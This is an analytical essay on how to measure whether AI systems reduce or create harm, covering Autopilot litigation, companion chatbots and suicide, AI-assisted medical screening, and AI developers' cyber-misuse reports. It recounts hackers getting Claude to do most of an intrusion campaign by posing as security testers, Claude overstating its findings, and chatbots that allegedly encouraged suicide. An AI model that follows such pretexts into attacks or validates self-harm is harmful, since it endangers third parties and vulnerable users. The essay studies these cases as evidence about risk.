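A Florida jury had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bore for a crash involving Autopilot, its earlier partial automation. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car detected a stop sign, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor warned him about them. It went through the intersection and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly hurt her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

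There was good evidence that McGee relied on Autopilot too much. In three months, the car had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which locked him out of the system. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the final trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from another. He testified that he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla's manual said that the automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on this road.

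There was also good evidence against blaming Autopilot. McGee admitted he knew it was his job to stop at the sign and could have seen the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. Drivers without Autopilot crash at that intersection too. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in a car without Autopilot. Nobody could establish whether Autopilot had induced the risk, even with a detailed record and the driver's own testimony.

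In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. According to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), it valued the losses at $59 million for the death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. CBT News reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jury apparently agreed with two of the plaintiffs' main theories, according to a commentary from Marquette University Law School: that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and that it should have done more to keep drivers attentive.

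In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that virtually any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while making most others safer, and that liability for those few would discourage companies from introducing features that save lives. Tesla thus accepted that risk compensation can happen but argued that it is rare. The evidence on emergency braking supports this, at least in the sense that any compensation has been too small to cancel the benefit. Nobody has shown that partial automation protects far more people than it endangers.

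Tesla also cited Florida cases for the principle that a company is not liable merely because its product gave someone "the opportunity to be careless". Giving people that opportunity is one of the main ways a system induces risk. A court may have good reasons to hold only the careless person responsible, but an evaluator who wants to know how many people get hurt has to count the resulting crashes.

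A large net benefit would not by itself have decided the case in Tesla's favor. Under one of Florida's tests, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Autopilot could be safer than no Autopilot and still fail this test if a version with stricter limits would have been safer still. Tesla replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019, and that only the Cadillac CT6 restricted it to certain roads. That is evidence of what was reasonable but not decisive, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

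Tesla has a better argument against the claim that the car should have braked. It maintains that no car sold in 2019 would have stopped at that speed for a vehicle parked outside its lane, let alone with the driver pressing the accelerator. Braking for such objects would also have caused more false alarms, and possibly new crashes. If companies had to pay whenever their emergency braking failed to do what no rival's could, they might well become reluctant to sell it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues similarly and calls such liability an "innovation tax". The concern is less convincing for limits on automatic steering, because a company can restrict where people use it and still sell them emergency braking.

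Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, with support from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

Even if Tesla remains liable, it may pay less. According to Tesla, a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $172 million (Michigan Public, 2025). The plaintiffs say the limit is based on all the compensation, including McGee's share, and so leaves the award intact. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to punishing Tesla at all when the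 jury found the driver primarily responsible. But punitive damages are meant to punish especially bad conduct, and a company's conduct could be that bad even if the driver's was worse.

### Dividing blame and dividing credit

The jury's division of fault suggests a way to score rescues. If Tesla was 33% to blame for the danger, it might have deserved 67% of the credit had the car stopped in time. This would allow partial credit for a rescue, and it seems fair to give a company less credit when it bears more of the blame.

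However, the percentages measure fault, not how much of the crash each party caused. McGee would have prevented the crash by looking up, and, if the plaintiffs were right about Autopilot, Tesla would have prevented it by restricting the system properly. Each party's conduct would then have been necessary for the whole crash, and no analysis of causes would produce a split of 67 to 33. The jury reached those numbers after hearing evidence about McGee's habits and beliefs, and companies can't hold a trial for each of the thousands of rescues they may record.

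Dividing responsibility this way can also make a harmful system look good. In the fleet where the system prevents 70 crashes and adds 87, suppose the company gets full credit for the 70, but juries blame it for only a quarter of the 87 and blame the drivers for the rest. The company's score is 70 − 22 = 48 crashes avoided, while the drivers are responsible for 65 crashes. Each figure might be a fair judgment of how that party behaved, yet there are 17 more crashes than before. The company could raise its score further by adding warnings that shift more blame to drivers, even if the drivers ignore them and just as many people get hurt.

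An evaluator therefore has to decide separately whether the system is worth having, who deserves credit for its rescues, and who owes compensation for its harms.

Whether an AI system is worth having depends on its net effect compared with realistic alternatives, who bears the harm, and what else people gain from it. A regulator should count a crash the system induced in full, even if the driver was entirely to blame, because better monitoring might have prevented it.

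Credit depends more on what the company did and could have foreseen. Engineers who build an excellent emergency brake deserve praise for it even if their colleagues sell a steering system that does more harm than the brake prevents. But the company deserves little praise for rescuing people from a danger it knowingly created and could easily have avoided.

Compensation depends on what happened to the injured person and whether someone else is legally responsible. A hospital that saves thousands of patients still has to pay for a negligent operation. But the Ethics Commission would not hold a manufacturer liable for a death from an airbag that inflates improperly if the company had done everything reasonable to minimize the risk, even though it regards the death as a wrong. Liability is also separate from Autopilot's overall effect on safety, so neither the verdict against Tesla nor a reversal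 on appeal would be evidence of whether Autopilot prevents more crashes than it causes.

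## Chatbots in a crisis and AI in medical screening

A chatbot can also help someone out of a danger that it made worse. Suppose a student talks to a chatbot every night for months, then tells it that she is thinking about suicide. It urges her to call a crisis line, and she does. The reply may have saved her life. But if the nightly conversations had replaced her friendships, she might never have considered suicide without the chatbot. As with the man asleep on the highway, the log of the rescue would be the same whether or not the AI had contributed to the danger.

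A chatbot's log is also weaker evidence than a car's, because nobody can calculate from a conversation whether a person would have attempted suicide, and the company rarely learns what the person did afterward.

### Thirty students who credited Replika

Some people say that a chatbot kept them alive. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 adult students who used Replika, an AI companion app. They recruited at random from a list of the app's users, accepted only people who had used it for more than a month, and gave each participant a $20 gift card. Thirty of the students, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. The abstract describes this as halting suicidal ideation, a weaker claim, because many people who think about suicide never attempt it.

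These answers deserve some weight, because the students had no obvious reason to invent them and knew their own state of mind better than any researcher could. The true number may be higher than thirty, since others may have had the same experience without mentioning it.

But each answer includes a guess about what would have happened without Replika. The student might have called a friend, or the urge might have passed. Even if all thirty guessed correctly, their answers concern only the moment of crisis, not whether months of talking to Replika had made that crisis more or less likely.

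To find that out, researchers would need to know how similar students fared without the app, but the survey included no such students. The paper's "Comparison Group" is the other 976 Replika users. Depression was more common among the thirty (23%) than among the others (6%), which helps show who credits Replika with saving them but not how many people it saves. Of all the students surveyed, 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in earlier research on American students. Lonely students may seek out companion apps, or the apps may make students lonelier. Maples and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether loneliness first drew these students to Replika.

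The survey also could not record the worst possible harm, any death to which Replika might have contributed, and it excluded anyone who gave up on the app after a bad first week. 404 Media found Reddit posts in which users shared screenshots of their Replikas encouraging suicide. Like the videos of sleeping drivers, the screenshots show that it happens but not how often. The site also reported that Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had promoted the app on podcasts by citing the suicide finding.

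Replika's companionship may not deserve all the credit for the rescues that did occur. When the students took the survey in late 2021, the app immediately referred users to crisis lines if they typed certain words about suicide, and it drew on scripts that clinical psychologists had written. A much simpler program could do the same without offering companionship, like a car with emergency braking but no automatic steering. It might have helped some of the thirty students just as well.

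### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" their son in planning his death, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing them. They also say it dissuaded him from telling them what he was thinking, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

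Both accounts could be accurate, because a long chat history can contain a hundred appeals to seek help as well as replies that made him less likely to do so.

OpenAI's figure is a count of messages that ChatGPT sent, so it would be the same whether Adam acted on some of them or ignored them all. Such a count also tends to rise with the danger. Someone who calls a crisis line after the first referral may never need a second, while someone who talks about suicide for months without getting help may receive dozens. If a company measured safety by counting referrals, the second person would raise its score far more than the first. Developers' counts of the misuse they have blocked can mislead for similar reasons.

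The referrals are still relevant to whether OpenAI acted responsibly, which is part of what a court has to decide. Adam's death doesn't show that referrals are useless, because people who got help after a referral have no reason to sue.

Measuring ChatGPT's effect on Adam would require knowing what he would have done without it. He might have confided in his parents, searched the web for the same information, or told nobody. If he was having suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, some of the risk already existed, but the chatbot could still have increased or reduced it.

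The family's lawyers also compare ChatGPT with a safer version of itself. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm. A chatbot that gave a crisis line's number and then refused to discuss methods would keep whatever benefit the referrals have. Ending the conversation would be riskier, because it could leave a person with nobody to talk to.

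The case is far from resolved, and the litigation could take years. A San Francisco judge coordinated it with other suits against OpenAI at the end of January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 suits and says the judge paused them until a trial judge took over, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13. In July, as the court began to plan the litigation, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. In October, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of various illegal activities (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

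### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 150,000 out of every 100 million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is rough because these conversations are rare and any system that finds most of them will also flag some harmless ones.

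This large number measures how many people were in danger while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Any product with so many users will have many who are in crisis for unrelated reasons, so the number is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. It also doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT helps.

OpenAI also tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimates that the share of replies that fell short in real conversations dropped by 65%. Clinicians helped set the standards and judge the replies, but when they rated the same reply, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

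Better replies are worthwhile and probably help some people. But these tests measure only how the model responds to someone in crisis, not whether that person gets help or whether the chatbot contributed to the crisis. If the share of poor replies falls by 65% but three times as many people in crisis turn to ChatGPT, they will receive about as many poor replies as before. Many more people would also receive good replies, so the overall effect would depend on what those people would have done without ChatGPT.

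OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This figure is closer to a measure of induced risk, because the attachment could not have developed without ChatGPT. But attachment is not always harmful, and some of these people might otherwise have had no company.

### Trials of chatbot use

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by assigning people to chatbots at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers varied whether people used text or voice, and measured outcomes including loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

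People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use instead of resulting from it. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial could compare ways of using one but could not show how people would have fared without one.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned some people to chat with Replika and others, for comparison, to play a game, and checked every day that they had done so. After three weeks, it found no significant overall effect on people's social lives. This is some evidence against a large, rapid effect on the average person. It is much less informative about people who seek out a companion and talk to it for hours a day, and the trial was far too small to detect an effect on suicide.

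### When software finds what the doctor missed

Researchers have run medical screening trials large enough to measure some of the outcomes that matter. Software can mark a suspicious spot on a scan that the doctor overlooked, which is a rescue if the spot is an early cancer. But a doctor who expects the software to mark such spots may look less carefully, so she might have found some of those cancers herself without the software.

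Suppose a doctor working alone finds 75 of every 100 cancers. With the software, she looks less carefully and finds 60, and the software catches 25 of the other 40. Together they find 85, only 10 more than she found alone, but the software's log lists 25 catches. If the software caught only 12 of the 40, they would find 72. Screening would be worse than before, but the log would still list 12 catches.

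Experiments suggest that doctors rely on such software too much. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes one in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. In another experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists received suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

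These figures don't measure how many cancers doctors miss in practice because of AI, since the researchers deliberately included many more AI errors than doctors would see in a hospital, and no patient's health depended on the answers. If real software rarely misses a cancer, doctors can perform badly on the few cases it misses and still find more cancers overall than they would without it.

### Detection without AI in four Polish clinics

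Doctors who get used to the software may also become worse at working without it, just as drivers may carry bad habits from assisted driving into manual driving.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such an effect at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In late 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not others, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

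In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

When the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That is about 3 points higher than the 22.4% on days without AI and about 3 points lower than the 28.4% from before the software arrived. A company could use the first comparison to report that its software raised detection, while a critic could use the second to report that it lowered detection. Chance could explain either difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had already become worse at working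 without it.

That is an important possibility, but this study isn't strong enough to establish it. Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods, and more than the software changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which would have helped to check this. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but a larger share were men, who have more adenomas than women. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

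Some of the details also raise doubts. Detection fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, which we would expect if those clinics had just had an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention on days without the software, which could be easier to reverse. At other clinics, doctors who adopted similar software kept finding adenomas at the same rate when they worked without it.

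### A trial of the whole procedure

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides much better evidence about doctors and software working together. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms without AI. In the other group, software first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

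Screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, although the radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings. But finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The higher count also doesn't show whether the radiologists had begun to miss cancers they would once have found.

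The researchers followed the women for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next scheduled round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93, or 12% fewer in the AI group. This is the best estimate, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial is good evidence that AI-supported reading was not much worse than standard reading at preventing interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI-supported reading was better.

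This design accounts for any loss of vigilance when radiologists use the AI. If a radiologist sees a low risk score, reads the images carelessly and misses a cancer, the AI group has one fewer cancer found at screening and may later have one more interval cancer, both of which make its results worse. As in the HIV trial, comparing the groups measures the total effect, so nobody has to guess which cancers the radiologist would have found without the software.

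The result applies only to the procedure the trial tested. The software hid its marks at first, and the radiologists were told to reveal them only at the end of a reading. This probably helped keep them examining the images themselves, although they could see the risk score from the start. A hospital that showed the marks immediately might get a worse result from the same software.

MASAI is also less able to detect the lasting change that the Polish researchers suspected. The same sixteen radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If using the AI made them less careful even when they read without it, detection in the standard group would have fallen too, and the AI would look better than it was. Researchers could avoid this by assigning whole clinics, instead of individual women, to use AI or not. Failing that, they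 could check whether detection in the standard group declined over the trial's 20 months.

The trial also leaves some of the benefit uncertain. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening might have found many of the others in the next round, when they would have been larger, but some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small but invasive and that the lowest-grade early cancers did not increase, which gives some reason for optimism. But as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many women received unnecessary treatment.

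### What a similar trial of chatbots would need

A chatbot trial modeled on MASAI would assign people to groups before any crisis began. A trial that enrolled only people who were already suicidal could test how well a chatbot responds, but it would miss any crises the chatbot had helped cause. Researchers would also have to keep everyone in the results, including people who stopped using the chatbot, and use health records and death registers as well as surveys to find out what happened to them. Otherwise, the trial would have the same gap as the Replika survey.

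Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose 0.5% of people without the chatbot would attempt suicide during the trial, and the chatbot reduced this to 0.4%. The researchers would need about 70,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, more in total than MASAI enrolled. They could use fewer people if they asked all participants about suicidal thoughts, which are much more common than attempts. But a chatbot could reduce the number of people who have such thoughts and still make attempts more likely among those who do.

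It would also be hard to keep a control group away from chatbots, since anyone with a phone can use one. Researchers could offer a free subscription to randomly chosen people who don't yet have one, then compare everyone offered it with everyone who wasn't. But if the offer raised the share who used a chatbot by only 20 percentage points, the difference between the groups would be a fifth of what it would be if everyone in one group used a chatbot and no one in the other did. The trial would then need about 25 times as many people.

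A company could more easily test one version of its chatbot against another. It might randomly assign consenting users to a version that remembers past conversations or one that doesn't, or test a version that regularly encourages lonely users to contact a friend. All users could keep the same crisis referrals, so nobody would have to go without help. The trial could show whether a particular feature leads to more crises than the referrals can make up for, but not whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. OpenAI has enough users to run such a trial, but it has no equivalent of Sweden's cancer registry, which let the MASAI researchers count the cancers that screening had missed.

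## AI developers' claims to have reduced risk

When a company reports that it has stopped people from misusing its AI model, or that the model has made software safer, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own counts, because nobody can randomly assign hackers to work with or without the model. Some of the harms counted as prevented may have been possible only because the company's model gave people the ability to cause them.

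### Attacks that Anthropic stopped

In September 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed that hackers were using Claude to break into other organizations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers belonged to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, and their roughly 30 targets included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. They got Claude to help by posing as employees of security firms who were testing defenses, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying affected organizations. The group succeeded against a handful of its targets.

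Anthropic does not estimate how many break-ins it prevented, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the group broke into 5 organizations and would have broken into 15 if Anthropic had not banned it. Anthropic could then claim to have prevented 10 break-ins. But if the group would have broken into only 3 without Claude, Claude's availability led to 2 additional break-ins. Alternatively, without Claude the group might have used a rival's unmonitored model and broken into 12 organizations. In that case, Claude's availability prevented 7 break-ins by drawing the group to a company that monitored its model.

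To find the real numbers, an investigator would have to know how the group worked before it had Claude and what it did after the ban. If it carried on at the same pace with another model, the ban achieved little. Anthropic can't tell, because it sees only what people do with Claude. The figure of 80% to 90% doesn't help much, because it is a share of the work, not the harm. If the group could have hired people to do the same work, Claude may have saved it money without adding any break-ins. Claude also reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results.

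A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), comes closer to the right question because it defines *uplift* as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, which is nearly the net effect for a single attacker. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But Anthropic still observes only the attacks with AI, and has to judge from their speed, scale and depth what the attackers would have done without it. It also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so nobody can estimate the total from them.

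Some of these operations did a lot of damage despite being "disrupted". In one, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A tally of disrupted operations would include this one as a success.

Counts of banned accounts are also hard to interpret. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts it knew enough about to analyze. If the number doubled the next year, the reason could be better detection, more customers or more crime. One hacker can also open many accounts.

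### Flaws found and fixed

Anthropic argues that it should offer a model that hackers can misuse because the same abilities are crucial for defense. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. By late May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

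The company gave more detail about open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but only 1,094 were serious, so the model often rated flaws too severely. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75. By November 2, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws of all severities in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes, or 12% (Anthropic, 2026).

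In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized the May figures, complaining that almost nobody had fixed the flaws and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but the secrecy makes its claims hard to check. Schneier also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, defenders could have found many of the same flaws without it, and so could attackers. However, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. This is some evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

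Outsiders have been able to check some of the findings Anthropic has since published. The security company VulnCheck found that maintainers had fixed 18 of them before Anthropic reported them. That is a small number, but it shows that some flaws would have been fixed anyway. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in its November update after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates.

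Attackers never use most flaws, so even a perfect count of fixed flaws doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws. Without the model, attackers would have exploited 2% of them, or 20. Maintainers fix 600 before anyone exploits them, but attackers get a similar model and exploit 10% of the other 400, or 40. The model's developer can truthfully report 600 flaws fixed, even though attackers exploited twice as many flaws as they would have without the model. If maintainers had fixed 800 in time, attackers would have exploited 20, the same number as without the model, and if they had fixed 900, attackers would have exploited only 10.

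Much depends on whether the fixes arrive before attackers get similar models. Anthropic reports that serious flaws take two weeks to fix on average, and that some maintainers have asked it to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up. It acknowledges that fast discovery combined with slow repair brings new risks. People also have to install each fix, and publishing it can show attackers where to look in systems that don't have it yet.

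Models are getting much better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests them on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder test, on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title broke in on every run that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost $168.

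AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the models can do, but don't measure what a customer could get them to do or how many attacks will follow. Nobody can calculate a net effect by subtracting these results from Anthropic's fixed flaws. That would require knowing how often people get around the safeguards, how many real networks are no better defended than the simulated one, and how many would-be attackers lack only skill or money that a model would make unnecessary.

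Records of actual attacks are better evidence of a net effect. As of September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, and nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). This might mean that attackers are now benefiting more than defenders, or only that hackers who would have attacked anyway have switched to AI, which would leave the total number of attacks unchanged. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to track the damage from all attacks and estimate what it would have been without AI.

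Anthropic also reports a clear individual rescue, in which Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. People committed this kind of fraud long before AI, so the risk was probably pre-existing, though an evaluator would want to know whether the criminal had used AI too.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

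The National Cyber Security Centre attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to freely available hacking software combined with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. If attackers can already get what they need, releasing another model may add little *marginal risk*, which is the risk beyond that posed by what is already available.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, centers on the added risk from models that anyone can download and modify. It argues that a critic who shows that such a model can write a convincing scam email must also show that it makes scams worse than existing tools do, given defenses such as spam filters. The paper found that most research on misuse had not established this.

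A company deciding about a single release should estimate marginal risk, which depends on how soon someone else would offer the same ability. AISI found that leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, a company that releases a dangerous ability makes it widely available only about half a year early. But AISI warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

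Releasing a model can also change the baseline, because competitors can train their own models on its answers, a practice called *distillation*. Anthropic's 2026 misuse report mentions an illicit case of this involving one of its most capable models. If competitors have an ability only because they copied it from a released model, that model's developer can't fairly argue that they would have had it anyway.

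Marginal risk becomes misleading when people apply it to one release after another, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the risk starts at 100 and each of five releases adds 10% to the previous level. Each developer can correctly say that its release made only a small difference, but together the five releases raise the risk by about 61%.

Two companies about to release equally dangerous models can each argue that their own model adds no risk because the other's will be available anyway. Yet the risk would not go up if neither company released its model. Removing one safeguard at a time led to the same mistake in the earlier example, where either FSD or emergency braking would have stopped the car.

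Some companies have written this reasoning into their safety frameworks, the published rules for handling dangerous models. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed something similar, on the grounds that the company would add little to the risk.

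A sensible argument for such clauses is that a safeguard does little good if every attacker can avoid it by using another company's model. OpenAI's conditions also prevent it from lowering its safeguards to match a rival's without disclosing it. But a series of adjustments could add up to a large increase in risk even if each one passed the test of not meaningfully increasing the current risk. To notice this, the company would have to compare the risk with a fixed starting point as well as with its most recent level.

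Organizations can drift in the same way without any rivals. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the lessons of past disasters to AI. It cites Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle, which found that a "normalization of deviance" at NASA obscured known dangers. The ratchet may be harder to stop than this drift, because everyone involved can estimate the latest increase in risk correctly and still accept it.

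### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safeguards can make things worse even if they work, whereas we have so far assumed that they at least reduce the risk from the model they protect. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk will improve her grip and let her climb higher, but it won't stop her from eventually falling. If she falls now, she may break a few bones, but with the chalk she will fall from a height that could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

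Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will eventually have a safety failure, which Cappelen and colleagues define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

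It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. This is like an offset above 100%, where drivers respond to protection by driving so much less carefully that total harm rises, except that here people respond by building more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to safety in general. Sterilizing surgical instruments, for example, does not obviously make them more dangerous later.

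An optimist can reject the first premise and say that safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a later disaster will involve more powerful AI. Safety would have to become almost perfect, and it depends on fallible people and equipment. They also think precise control is much harder than destruction. Even if AI helped to keep AI safe, a brief period in which the danger got ahead might be enough for a disaster.

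However, the argument depends heavily on failure being nearly certain. Suppose that without safety measures a disaster is sure to happen and does 10 units of harm. With them, it would come later and do 15 units, but has only a 60% chance of happening. The expected harm is then 9 units, so the measures are worth having, as they would be at any chance below two-thirds. But if the later disaster did 100 units of harm, the chance would have to be below 10%. Disagreement about the argument may therefore be mainly about how much worse a later failure would be and whether we could avoid it altogether.

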